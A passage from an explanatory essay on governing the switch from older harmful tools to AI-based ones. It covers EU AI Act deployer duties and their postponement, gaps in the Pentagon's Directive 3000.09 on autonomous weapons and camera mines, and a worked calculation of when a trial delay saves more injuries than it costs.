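The AI Act requires deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the maker and the authorities. They must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

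None of these duties applies yet to the uses in the Act's main list, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

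Even then, the Act will cover few of the tools discussed here. It covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so a successor to Smart Check would probably fall under it. But its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the Act doesn't apply to military systems.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The American rules for weapons that select their own targets come closest to the third condition. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. It must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions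 from an operator, so a drone without a communications link has to break off.

The list of changes that require a new review doesn't include an increase in quantity, so a weapon approved for a few hundred uses could go into mass production without one if its software and targets stay the same. Some systems are also exempt from the review, such as supervised guns that defend a base against incoming missiles.

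The directive also excludes mines. M-25-21 excludes AI that is part of a national security system and refers readers to other policies, including Directive 3000.09. So an American camera mine could fall outside both. The Pentagon's mine policy would still limit how long the mine stays live, but that policy was written for mines with timers and doesn't address how often a camera may mistake a child for a soldier.

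Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had needed a review, and that officials could waive it for urgent military need. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver and its rationale to the defence committees within 30 days, though the public may still not see these reports.

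The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, due in early September. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's list of current directives, still showed the January 2023 version in August, and no replacement appears to have come out since. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' control. A Senate committee had meanwhile approved a bill that stresses human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

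None of the three sets of rules requires a date for retiring the old tool or a numerical threshold at which use must stop. An organisation that wants those conditions has to write them into its own approval or contract.

### Weighing the delay

The serious objection to these conditions is that people are stepping on pressure mines while engineers run trials. Conditions two to five need not delay the switch, because officials can write limits and stopping rules while the factory is being built. The trial, however, can postpone it.

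In the border valley, with its invented figures, pressure mines hurt 22 villagers a year and camera mines would hurt seven. If the camera mine works as promised, delaying the switch for a three-month trial therefore means 3.75 more injuries. But suppose there is a chance q that the camera mine doesn't work, perhaps because the camera fails in snow, and that it then hurts 40 people a year. If the army would take a whole year to notice, the trial would prevent 18 injuries. The trial reduces expected injuries when 18q is greater than 3.75(1 − q), or when q is above about 17%. After Kuwait and Lebanon, few people should be confident that the chance of a serious failure in the field is lower than that.

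A good stopping rule weakens the case for waiting. If the army would notice the fault and go back to pressure mines within two months, the faulty mine would bring the year's total to 25 instead of 40. The trial would then save only three people, and it would be worth running only if q were above 56%. An army that can count mistakes quickly can therefore switch sooner. It could also switch first on the few paths where pressure mines hurt the most people and run the trial for the rest.

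Delaying the switch does no harm where nobody is using the old tool. Finland won't have its new mines before 2028 and doesn't plan to lay them in peacetime, so it could test a camera mine for a year without the delay hurting anyone. The bank's two tools disagreed on 2,000 of 100,000 payments. If it handles a million payments a month, each month of silent running means about 14,800 more honest payments stopped and 800 more frauds missed. But the bank can switch back in an afternoon if the model fails, so a few weeks of silent running may be enough.
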